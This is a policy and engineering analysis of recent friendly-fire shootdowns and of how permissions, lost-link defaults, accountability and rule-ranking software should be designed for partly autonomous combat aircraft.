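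| Strike group's military lawyer | Saw at 23:25 that a track labelled as a cruise missile was showing as friendly | Investigation, through Air Force Times |
| Battle watch captain | Gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement | Investigation, through Air Force Times |
| Admiral commanding the strike group | Should have stopped the shot at the second jet | Investigation, through Task & Purpose |
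| Operator on Gettysburg | Had received a friendly reply from the first jet earlier, but did not stop the engagement | Eyer, in Station HYPO |
| Another operator on Gettysburg | Recognised the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button; the message got stuck in the computer | Eyer, in Station HYPO |
| Person on the carrier | Said over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act | Eyer, in Station HYPO |

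Someone also called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that calls to cease fire were ignored or not heard. Gettysburg fired its two missiles about a minute apart, so only a very quick order could have prevented the second launch. The silence after that launch mattered mainly because the ship was tracking a third jet.

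#### Blame and repairs

The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available aboard the ship. They also found that he had lost situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) adds that the investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted that he had failed to assess the strike group's total risk.

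The captain lost his command in January 2025. The Navy has not said who else it disciplined. An official said that the identification fault affected other ships, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting problems in Aegis, the combat system that Gettysburg used. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives.

These repairs support Eyer's view that the fault was not confined to one ship. They do not excuse the captain, who could have asked whether the equipment was working. But a watch team could hardly allow for a failure it did not know about, and the investigation found that the failures had not been properly reported up the chain of command.

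### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Much less is known about the friendly-fire losses of 2026. At about 7 a.m. on 2 March, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US Air Force F-15Es. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake, and CENTCOM announced an investigation.

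"Air defences" can mean missile batteries or fighters. Unnamed people familiar with the case suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 of shooting down the F-15Es, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. It was unclear whether the American jets' identification equipment was switched on. If a fighter pilot fired, comparisons with Patriot may be misleading, because the pilot may have been close enough to see the jets. Neither account establishes what the pilot or battery crew saw, how long they had to decide, or whether software misidentified the F-15Es.

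A former US Air Force fighter pilot told the magazine that a missing identification reply would not have justified an attack, because the F-15Es would also have needed to show hostile intent. That is true under a conduct-based rule, but if Kuwait was using a status-based one, the justification would depend on whether its forces had identified the jets properly. Kuwaiti forces had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before.

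On 4 December 2026, a US Air Force F-16 pilot ejected near the coast of Oman, by the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later, in a preliminary assessment, CENTCOM attributed the ejection to "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Iranian forces had been launching drones and missiles at commercial ships and American forces in the area. The pilot was in good condition, and a full investigation was under way.

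Aviation Week's *Friendly Fire Caused U.S. Air Force F-16 Crash Near Iran* (2026) describes the jet as shot down, while Slayton says it was unclear whether anything had hit it. CENTCOM's wording is consistent with both accounts. A pilot may eject before a missile arrives, as the first Super Hornet's crew did over the Red Sea. The assessment doesn't explain the incorrect targeting, so it offers no evidence that automation was responsible.

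### What automation contributed

| Loss | How the shot came about | What is known about automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The battery crew fired in self-defence | The computer misclassified the jet, and the crew accepted the classification |
| F/A-18, 2003 | An order to make launchers ready led to a shot | On Hawley's account, the system reported a false missile and then fired automatically |
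| Super Hornet, 2024 | The captain decided to fire | Faulty equipment left the jet unidentified; the published findings do not blame automatic firing |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Kuwaiti air defences fired, possibly from a fighter | No contribution established |
| F-16, 2026 | Another US aircraft targeted it | No contribution established |

Only the second case involved a machine firing when nobody meant it to. In the other two cases with detailed findings, people chose to fire after trusting information from a machine. Requiring a person to approve each shot would probably have saved White, but people did approve the shot that killed the Tornado's crew.

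In the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, operators treated a missing friendly reply as a sign of danger. A missing reply can mean that an aircraft is hostile, that its transponder is broken, or that the equipment sending the query is not working. A display that showed when the ship's own equipment was unreliable would have given Gettysburg's watch a reason to check by radio. A similar display would have helped the Patriot crew less, because the main fault was on the Tornado.

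Automation may also prevent mistakes. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, points out that people often misidentify targets too. In one analysis of operations in Afghanistan, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and human operators made most of those errors. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Work attributes the shootdown to commanders overloaded by several threats at once, and argues that better software for combining the data might have prevented it.

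The Afghan figures do not show that machines are more accurate, because people presumably made most of the identifications. But Work's argument about overload is plausible and compatible with Hawley's doubts about human supervision. Software can help a busy crew combine reports from several sensors if it receives them. Gettysburg had a system for sharing radar data that, according to Eyer, would have identified the jet independently. The system was out of order that night, and the ship had not reported the failure.

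## Choosing what an autonomous aircraft may decide, and who remains answerable

A crew can settle a conflict between rules when it arises, using what it can see and hear. With an autonomous aircraft, people have to settle the conflict before take-off, or the aircraft has to refer it to a person over a link that may fail. Policymakers choose which kinds of decision to hand over to the aircraft. Commanders set the permissions for an operation, planners turn them into zones, times and lists, and engineers turn those into software. They all have more time than a pilot but know less about the situation the aircraft will meet.

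The extra time lets planners find a safety turn that leads into neutral airspace and correct it the day before, whereas a crew might discover it at night with a dead radio. But when no order covers a situation, a pilot can still work out what the commander would have wanted. Software will also act in that situation, and nobody will have decided how unless someone chose a default beforehand.

Suppose the coalition protecting relief flights in the earlier example starts using collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), which are uncrewed, partly autonomous jets built to fly with crewed fighters. One pilot leads four of them along the edge of the protected area. The air commander still has the authority to permit force against intruders. The coalition has to decide what the four jets may do without human approval.

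### Sorting the decisions

The answer depends on whether planners can write the rule beforehand, how much judgement the decision needs, how much time there is, and whether anyone can undo a mistake. A reasonable starting point for the four jets would be:

| Decision | Can planners write the rule beforehand? | Judgement needed | Time available | Can anyone undo an error? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
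| Route | Mostly | Little | Minutes | Usually, by turning back | The aircraft |
| Spacing from other aircraft | Yes | Little | Seconds | Not after a collision | The aircraft, which reports afterwards |
| Airspace compliance | Yes for published zones; less so for written exceptions | Some, when two measures disagree | Seconds to minutes | The aircraft can leave, but a border incident may have consequences | The aircraft stays out; a person grants exceptions |
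| Identification | Partly; planners can list the evidence but not every combination | A lot, when the evidence conflicts | Seconds to minutes | Yes, until someone acts on it | The aircraft gathers evidence; a person declares a contact hostile |
| Weapon release | Only for narrow kinds of target | The most | Seconds to minutes | Rarely | A person, except against specified threats such as incoming missiles |
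| Breaking off an attack | Yes | Little | Seconds | Usually, by attacking later | The aircraft, or any person involved |

The case for a human decision is strongest where a mistake is permanent and the rule leaves a lot to judgement. The aircraft should handle its own spacing, even though a collision can't be undone, because the rule is simple, everyone agrees on the aim, and there is no time to ask the pilot. Weapon release is just as irreversible, but it requires judging what the target is, who is near it and whether the attack is worth the harm.

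Identification is the easiest decision to hand over to software by accident. A jet can measure a contact's speed and height, send an electronic query and compare the track with civil flight plans faster than a pilot could. If it then labels the contact "hostile", a busy pilot may accept the label without checking it. In the 2003 Tornado shootdown, the computer's classification also determined who was allowed to fire. A commander who controls weapon release but leaves identification to software therefore has less control than the orders suggest.

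Whether the jets may fire without asking depends on the target. A missile closing on a relief flight has nobody aboard, flies like little else and leaves no time for a radio call, so the coalition might let the jets shoot it down on their own. That permission needs strict criteria, because Patriot's computer mistook the Tornado for a missile. The air commander has kept the decision to fire on a crewed aircraft that breaks the flight ban, so engineers have no authority to put that decision into the software.

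Anyone may stop an attack by a crew, and the same should apply to an attack by an autonomous aircraft. A false alarm usually means one missed opportunity. The harm could be greater if the jet is a relief flight's only protection from an attacker, or if an enemy learns which decoys make the jets turn away.

### When the link fails

A jet that loses contact with its pilot needs a default that other people can predict. A cautious one would be:

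1. Start no new attack, and treat an unanswered request as refused.
2. Keep clear of other aircraft and closed airspace.
3. Try the remaining links for a fixed time, such as two minutes.
4. Fly a published route to a holding area away from civil traffic.
5. Land at an assigned airfield when fuel falls to a set level.

At 480 knots the jet covers 16 nautical miles in two minutes, so if the patrol line is close to a border, the jet should circle while it tries to reconnect. Planners should put the lost-link route in the airspace control order and tell the air defence batteries about it. The fault that cut the link may also have disabled the jet's identification equipment, and the batteries would then see an unknown aircraft flying towards them.

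Permissions granted before the link failed are harder to handle. Suppose the coalition is now at war, and a commander has approved an attack on one radar between 0200 and 0210. The link fails at 0203. At 0205 the commander learns that civilians are sheltering beside the radar and cancels the attack, but the jet never receives the message. A permission should therefore survive a lost link only if the commander accepted, when giving it, that recalling the jet might be impossible. Such a permission should name the target, the area and an expiry time. A permission to attack whatever radars the jet might find should lapse as soon as the link fails.

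The main objection to holding fire is that an enemy could disarm the whole force by jamming it. The objection is weaker in the relief operation, where crewed fighters would still be there and losing an uncrewed jet costs money rather than a life. It is much stronger in a large war, where jamming may last for days and jets that never fire without a link would be of little use in air combat. Commanders would then want wider permissions. The authority that approves the rules of engagement (ROE) should make that choice, rather than an engineer adjusting a setting, because it changes when a force may kill.

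### How many aircraft one pilot can supervise

The US Air Force has ordered two CCA designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. It expects them to enter service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032. F-22 pilots are expected to be the first to control them from the air. Trevithick (2026) says in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* that it is unclear how many drones the Air Force expects one person to manage. Suggestions range from three to eight per crewed fighter.

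On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior officer in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned that a "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators. Once the service connects all its sensors, Cropsey added, "we risk drowning people in the data". Cropsey wants pilots to face only simple choices and crews to make their mistakes in simulators first.

The pilot's workload depends as much on how many requests each jet sends as on the number of jets. In an invented example, each jet sends one request every two minutes, and each request takes 20 seconds to answer. Three jets would use half the pilot's time, six would use all of it, and eight would need 160 seconds of attention in every 120, while the pilot also has to fly a fighter. Requiring every jet to request approval for everything looks cautious but may give people less control, because the pilot starts approving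 requests unread or the requests expire.

Designers can reduce the pilot's workload by letting the jets handle spacing and routes without asking, and by combining four reports of the same contact into one question. They can also have the system treat silence as refusal, so that the jets don't fire when the pilot is too busy to answer, though this may leave a relief flight undefended. Touchscreen tablets have been the main interface so far, and a pilot in a hard turn may struggle to use one.

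A display can also be too simple. If the screen shows only "hostile: approve?", the pilot can answer in two seconds but has no grounds for doubting the label. A better display would add the one or two facts most likely to change the pilot's mind, such as a failed identification query or a civil airway nearby.

### What current policy requires

American policy rests on the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and last known to have changed in January 2023. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes its main definitions. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. By that definition, a semi-autonomous jet that loses its link may finish an attack on a selected target but may not choose another.

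Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase does not require a person to approve each shot. A Defense Department official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop". That claim goes beyond the directive's definitions, which allow for weapons that fire without further human input.

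Other requirements in the directive are relevant to overload. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), operators and commanders need training and procedures that explain what the system can and cannot do in realistic conditions, and the interface must be "readily understandable" to trained operators. An eight-jet display that pilots could not follow would arguably breach the directive, regardless of how the software behaved.

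Human Rights Watch (2023) thought the 2023 revision too weak because officials could still waive some senior reviews and key terms remained ambiguous. Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense thought it clarified the existing review process, adding a flowchart and a working group, but set no major new limits.

The 2023 text may no longer apply. On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was 3 September. That week, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *Trump's AI mandate*, still treated the update as work to come. Anyone quoting the 2023 wording should first check which version is in force.

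A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to warn about a hasty rewrite. Gallego (2026) credited the 2023 procedures with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits, allow termination and resist manipulation. He said looser rules could lead to friendly fire, which an enemy might deliberately provoke. Gallego had not seen the updated text, so his letter is not evidence that the update weakened anything.

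Congress may settle part of this by statute. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would require human supervision, a means of stopping the system, manual fail-safes and records of how the system selected targets. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also require compliance with rules of engagement and set up a database of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would check the systems, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

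In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Software is taking a larger part in choosing targets before any weapon is involved. New US targeting doctrine, approved in April, opens the way to this, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if the operator picked its target from a list that software drew up. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes treating the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon system, which would include the software that draws up the list.

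#### Allies and international talks

Allied governments use similar phrases with slightly different meanings. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists several. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and its wider doctrine refers to meaningful human control through involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, jointly called for "meaningful human control". A planner cannot tell from any of these phrases whether a jet may fire on an incoming missile without a human order, so allies who agree on the wording may still write different permissions.

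States party to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. A campaign coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Government experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterward whether to make it binding. Until then, commanders have to work from existing law and their own governments' policies.

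### Whether people can delegate legal judgement

Opponents of delegation point out that distinction, proportionality and precautions are duties of the people who plan, order or carry out attacks. A machine has no legal duties, and no court can punish it. Software also has no agreed scale for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, because the value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on what the army plans to do next. Opponents conclude that a person must judge each attack, close enough to the time to rely on current facts. The ICRC, quoted in Jurist, similarly calls for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control.

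The premises are sound, but they don't fully support the conclusion. People already make legal judgements in advance. Someone who launches a cruise missile at a radar may have to judge the likely harm an hour before the missile arrives. If a commander approves an attack on one known radar, in an empty area, within a ten-minute window, the commander has made the judgement and the aircraft carries it out.

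The premises do support limiting the scope and duration of a single approval. A commander who approves attacks on "any air defence radar in the province this week" cannot know who will be near each radar when it is attacked. The proper limit depends on how quickly the facts change. An approval might stay sound for hours over open sea, but only for minutes in a city where people are fleeing.

If a bus stopped beside the radar after the commander had approved the attack, a pilot who saw it would break off. Planners can give an autonomous jet a rule with the same effect, such as calling off the attack if its camera detects any vehicle within 300 metres of the radar that was absent from the approved image. The jet can apply this rule without estimating military advantage. The rule will sometimes stop a lawful attack, and an enemy could exploit it by parking a lorry next to every radar, though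 doing so to use civilians as a shield would be unlawful. Because the rule only allows the jet to call off attacks, never to approve them, the legal judgement stays with the commander.

#### The case for machines

Supporters of autonomy reply that people are poor at following rules under pressure. At Tarnak Farms, Schmidt released his bomb after the controller had told him to hold fire. An uncrewed jet has no pilot who fears dying, so it could have stayed high and looked again despite the risk of being hit. Software can also be programmed to obey "hold fire" every time. Work's point about misidentification applies here too, since people make many of the errors that critics fear from machines.

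Reliable obedience to orders prevents accidents only if the orders describe what friendly forces actually do. In the Black Hawk shootdown, the written orders required fighters to enter the zone first and gave helicopters a code that the Black Hawks were not using. Local practice had moved away from the orders, so software that followed them exactly would have had more reason to suspect the helicopters.

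A software fault also affects every aircraft that runs the software. Two tired pilots may misread the same kind of flash on different nights, but 500 jets with the same faulty classifier would all misread it, perhaps on the same night. Once engineers find the fault, they can correct the whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with pilots. Until then, the jets can keep making the same mistake, and an enemy who discovers the fault can create the conditions that trigger it, which is the manipulation Gallego fears.

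A more promising use of machines is to check human decisions. At Kunduz the gunship's crew had the correct coordinates for its target but aimed at the hospital instead. The camera operator's doubt reached the navigator but no one else. Software could have compared the aim point with the ordered coordinates and kept the guns locked until someone explained the difference. It could also have checked the aim point against a list of protected sites. The gunship had taken off without its chart of those sites, so this check would have worked only if the software also kept the guns locked while the list was missing.

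Such checks fail if they interrupt too often, because a pilot who has seen nineteen false warnings is likely to dismiss the twentieth. Designers should reserve them for errors that are both grave and easy to measure, such as a mismatch between coordinates. A check like this does not depend on autonomy and could protect crewed aircraft now.

### Who is answerable when it goes wrong

People sometimes say that if an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, nobody will be answerable. The claim runs together several kinds of responsibility.

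| Who | Answerable for | How others can hold them to account |
|---|---|---|
| State | Breaches of international law by its armed forces, with or without autonomous weapons | Claims by other States, and international courts that have jurisdiction |
| Commander | Deciding to use the aircraft, setting its limits and staffing its supervision | Military discipline, courts martial and war crimes trials |
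| Operator | Approvals given and warnings ignored, as far as time and the display allowed | Military discipline, courts martial and war crimes trials |
| Developer | Sound design, honest test results and disclosure of known faults | Contract claims, and fraud or liability law |

Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, the conduct of a State's organs, including its armed forces, counts as conduct of the State. A government cannot avoid responsibility merely because no soldier fired the weapon. The State is responsible only if its conduct breached an international rule, however, and it may dispute that a careful attack that went wrong did so. The United States paid compensation, without accepting legal liability, for the Iranian airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. Victims' families may also depend on their own government to press a claim.

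The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war and the applicable ROE. The official quoted by NOTUS likewise placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. The accountability section of Trump's June memorandum concerns surveillance, free speech and other civil liberties, not targeting.

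Proving a crime is harder. Article 28 of the Rome Statute can make commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known and failed to act. But software cannot form criminal intent, so a malfunction is not a crime that a commander failed to prevent. Prosecutors would have to show that a person committed an offence, for example by launching a weapon knowing that it could not distinguish soldiers from civilians.

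#### Three versions of one accident

Suppose one of the four CCA mistakes a relief transport for an intruder and shoots it down. In the first version, testers had warned in their reports that the identification software misidentified propeller aircraft in heavy rain, and the air commander sent the jets out in a storm. The commander is plainly answerable, perhaps criminally.

In the second case, the pilot approved the shot after four seconds, while supervising eight jets and evading a missile. Responsibility should rest mainly with whoever set a workload that made real review impossible, because the pilot did not choose the number of jets or design the display. An inquiry would need to examine the staffing decision as well as the cockpit recording, since investigators may otherwise stop at the pilot, whose name is next to the approval.

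In the third case, everyone has acted reasonably, but a fault appears that careful testing missed. The claim about an accountability gap is partly right here, because there may be nobody to convict. The State must still explain what happened, repair the fault and answer any legal claim. The same gap already exists when people are in charge, as in the Tornado case, where the battery crew had followed its rules of engagement.

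Autonomy could still widen the gap. After a crewed attack, investigators can usually question a pilot, a controller and a commander about decisions made in one night. An autonomous attack may depend on many small, defensible choices made by dozens of people over several years. Commanders can counter this by naming an officer answerable for every permission they load into an aircraft, including the defaults, and by keeping a log of what the software detected and why it acted. The records in the Senate draft would serve that purpose. Investigators need a log to tell the first version of the accident from the third, although it does not show who was at fault.

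The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command running in initial form by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's stated mission includes building and sustaining uncrewed forces across the services. If it also supplies the standard settings for those forces, its orders should specify which settings an air commander may change and who is answerable for those left unchanged.

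Developers' responsibility depends partly on how much control they keep. Trump's memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military relies on, or materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. In early 2026 the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Governments have a serious reason to want this control, because a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a war. But a government that takes full control of how a system is used also takes on more responsibility for that use. The developer would still be answerable for concealing a fault. American law largely shields contractors who build to precise specifications that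 the government approved, provided they warned the government of the dangers they knew about.

### Whose rules bind an allied autonomous aircraft

Newdick (2026) reports in *How The USAF Is Preparing For European Allies* that interest in CCA is growing among European allies and that US air forces in Europe are working to make the different systems operate together. An American pilot may therefore one day direct a jet that belongs to another country. In Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, the US Air Force's headquarters staff ask what legally defines the nationality of such a system and how a coalition should handle differing national ROE. They pose these as research questions and do not answer them.

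The same page summarises a 2025 thesis by Lars Okmark on crewless ships. Under the law of the sea, a ship is expected to have a master and proper manning, so Okmark finds the nationality and liability of a fully autonomous ship uncertain. The problem is smaller for military aircraft. The Harvard manual on air warfare defines a military aircraft as one that a State's armed forces operate, that carries the State's military markings, that a member of its armed forces commands, and that a crew under military discipline controls, mans or preprograms. Because the crew may preprogram the aircraft, the definition can cover one with nobody aboard or at the controls.

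That definition works well when only one country is involved. If an ally owns, marks and programs the jet while an American pilot directs it, the markings suggest that the ally is operating it, but the person in control suggests that the United States is. Governments should agree beforehand which of them operates the aircraft. The owner is the sensible default, and its ROE would then apply to the jet whoever is directing it.

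The American pilot's rules still apply to the pilot's orders, and restrictions from different authorities ordinarily add up, so in practice the jet has to comply with both the American rules and the ally's. Suppose the ally requires a person to identify every target by eye, while the American ROE forbid attacks within five miles of the border. The jet may then attack only targets that someone has identified by eye and that are more than five miles from the border.

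Self-defence rules can still surprise an American pilot who is directing an ally's autonomous jet. If the ally's forces need permission from their capital to defend foreign aircraft, the jet will not fire to save the pilot, although an American jet might. The pilot needs to learn this at the briefing. A coalition that already keeps a matrix of national differences could add a column for each country's autonomous aircraft, because a government may let its pilots do things it does not let its software do.

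An ally's national representative in the air operations centre can withhold its aircraft from a target, but cannot do so in time when decisions take seconds. The representative could instead approve types of target before the mission, and the ally's own staff could load those limits into the jet. This keeps the veto but makes it less precise, since a representative who has approved "mobile missile launchers" cannot object to one that has stopped outside a school. A rule that makes the jet break off near buildings on a preset list would cover some of those cases.

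Handing over control in flight raises the same problem. Trevithick reports that the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to exchange control of drones seamlessly. Those services answer to one defense secretary. Allies have no such shared superior, so a handover between them should fail unless the new pilot's display shows the drone's national limits and the permissions still in force.

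States may also share responsibility. Under the 2001 articles, when one State places an organ at another's disposal, the organ's conduct can count as the borrowing State's act if the organ is exercising that State's governmental authority. Coalition commanders usually receive only limited control over allied forces, so the lending State would probably remain responsible for its jet, while the United States could be responsible for an unlawful order from its own pilot.

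The countries these aircraft fly over also have an interest. Gallego asked the Pentagon whether, and how often, it briefs allies on autonomous weapons that it fields in their territory or moves through it. A host government that first heard of such a weapon after an accident might close its bases or airspace to American forces, including crewed aircraft.

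## Writing the order of the rules into software

A commander can tell a pilot that rules of engagement (ROE) outrank a squadron procedure and expect the pilot to apply that sensibly. To write the same ranking into software, engineers have to define what counts as a breach of each rule, how to measure its seriousness, and what the aircraft should do when every available action breaks a rule. Much of the published work on this comes from people who build self-driving cars and crewless ships.

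### A veto before each action

The simplest method is to block forbidden actions. Around 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues built a prototype with US Army funding and ran it in a simulator. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Their governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the machinery that carries it out, and examines every proposed use of lethal force.

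Each rule in the governor is a short record of whether the rule forbids or requires force, where it comes from, whether it is switched on, and what condition triggers it. One example forbids firing if the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The governor keeps the laws of war in a long-term store, which people can change only with two-key permission, and the ROE for the mission in a separate short-term store.

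The governor works in four steps:

1. It turns sensor data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
2. It checks every active prohibition. If one applies, it blocks the shot and reports which one.
3. It checks that at least one active rule requires force. If none does, it blocks the shot.
4. It searches the available weapons and firing positions for the least harmful combination, and blocks the shot if the harm is still too high for that target.

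The third step fits real ROE badly because they mostly permit force and seldom require it. A commander who used the governor would have to rewrite permissions as duties. In the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown, the lead F-15 pilot treated his permission much like a duty.

Arkin told science and technology writer Hyman that he did not know whether the Pentagon would use the design, because researchers hand in a project and hear little back.

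A veto suits weapons because an aircraft can nearly always hold fire. It suits navigation less well because a jet in flight has to keep moving. If a storm blocks the jet's route and every detour breaks a rule, a set of vetoes forbids every detour, even though flying straight on is no safer.

There are too many such cases for engineers to write an exception for each. Husain and Porter (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Approaches To UCAV Autonomy*, argued that designers of uncrewed combat aircraft cannot imagine every situation, and that a new sensor may force them to rewrite many rules. They proposed a neural network that learns which action to choose, with a filter that sets a hard limit on its actions. The filter would stop the worst actions, but the network would still decide which lesser rule to break, and a commander could not read its priorities beforehand.

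### Choosing the least serious breach

A self-driving car behind a broken-down lorry must either cross a solid line or wait. Engineers call the search for the least serious set of rule breaches minimum-violation planning. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) describes the aim as meeting the most important parts of a specification when an aircraft, car or robot cannot meet all of it. In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013), researchers tried the idea on an autonomous golf cart, which left its lane to pass a stalled vehicle and then returned.

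Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a version for the cars of their company, nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse breach. The scale guides the car once compliance is impossible. For example, a speed rule that counts the seconds spent above the limit gives a speeding car a better score if it slows down, while a rule that scores all speeding the same does not. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a person still brakes.

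The rulebook then ranks the rules, and the ranking can determine whom the car hits. In one experiment, researchers made the software of a research car detect two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, too close for it to stop. When the software treated all collisions alike, it planned to swerve into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake before hitting a vehicle. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked higher, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way. Censi and colleagues think public debate and national or global regulation should settle such priorities, rather than engineers. For a military aircraft, whoever approves the ROE makes the choice.

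### Three routes round a storm

In an invented example, a storm closes the planned route of an uncrewed jet that is flying in formation with a crewed fighter. The jet's software finds three other routes. Route A crosses an active artillery zone for 20 seconds. Route B goes 2 kilometres into a buffer that the ROE add along a neutral country's border, without reaching the border. Route C takes the jet out of formation for 60 seconds.

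| Route | Law | ROE (km) | Airspace order (seconds) | Procedure (seconds) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

Strict ranking works like alphabetical order. The software compares the routes on the highest rule and uses the next one only to break ties. No route breaks the law, so the software eliminates Route B for breaking the ROE, then Route A for breaking the airspace order, which leaves C. The length of C's detour doesn't affect the result, so C would still win if it took ten minutes instead of 60 seconds.

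The last column instead uses a weighted sum, which adds 10 points for each kilometre in the buffer, 2 for each second in the artillery zone and 1 for each second out of formation. Route B is chosen because it has the lowest total, although of all the rules the routes break, it breaks the highest-ranked one. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a textbook treatment, similarly gives each rule a penalty and has the planner minimise the penalties.

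B wins because, in a weighted sum, a large breach of a low-ranked rule can outweigh a small breach of a high-ranked one. The ROE have the heaviest weight, but B breaks them by only two units, while C breaks the procedure by sixty. These weights make one kilometre of border buffer worth ten seconds out of formation, a rate that nobody who approved the ROE agreed to. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) states in mathematical terms that a weighted sum places all the rules at equal rank. The result also depends on the units. If an engineer measured the buffer in metres and kept the weight of 10, B would score 20,000 instead of 20.

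Better weights help only until the situation changes. With 31 points per kilometre and 4 per second in the artillery zone, A scores 80, B 62 and C 60, so C wins with the lowest total. If the detour takes 65 seconds instead of 60, B wins again. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) lists this dependence on the scenario among the drawbacks of weights, along with the effort of tuning them and how easily they are misread.

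Halder and colleagues encode a strict ranking of rules in a single number, which ordinary planning software handles more easily. They round each breach into steps and reserve separate digits for each rule. In the storm example, suppose the software counts breaches in whole units up to 999. It could multiply the ROE breach by 1,000,000 and the airspace breach by 1,000, and add the procedure breach. Route A scores 20,000, B scores 2,000,000 and C scores 60, so the software chooses C, which has the lowest score. The airspace and procedure breaches together can add at most 999,999, which is always less than the 1,000,000 added by one unit of an ROE breach.

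Without rounding, no fixed weights could put the ROE ahead of formation-keeping in every case, because even a one-millimetre breach of the ROE would have to outweigh an hour out of formation. But rounding has legal consequences. If the software rounds down to whole kilometres, a jet 900 metres inside the buffer counts as outside it. Whoever approves the ROE should therefore also approve the rounding steps.

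#### Tolerances

One good argument for weights is that a strict ranking would send the jet away from its formation for an hour to avoid one second at the edge of the artillery zone, which no sensible commander would want. The problem gets worse when the software has to estimate risks, because a tiny difference in the estimated risk of breaking a high rule can then outweigh every lower rule.

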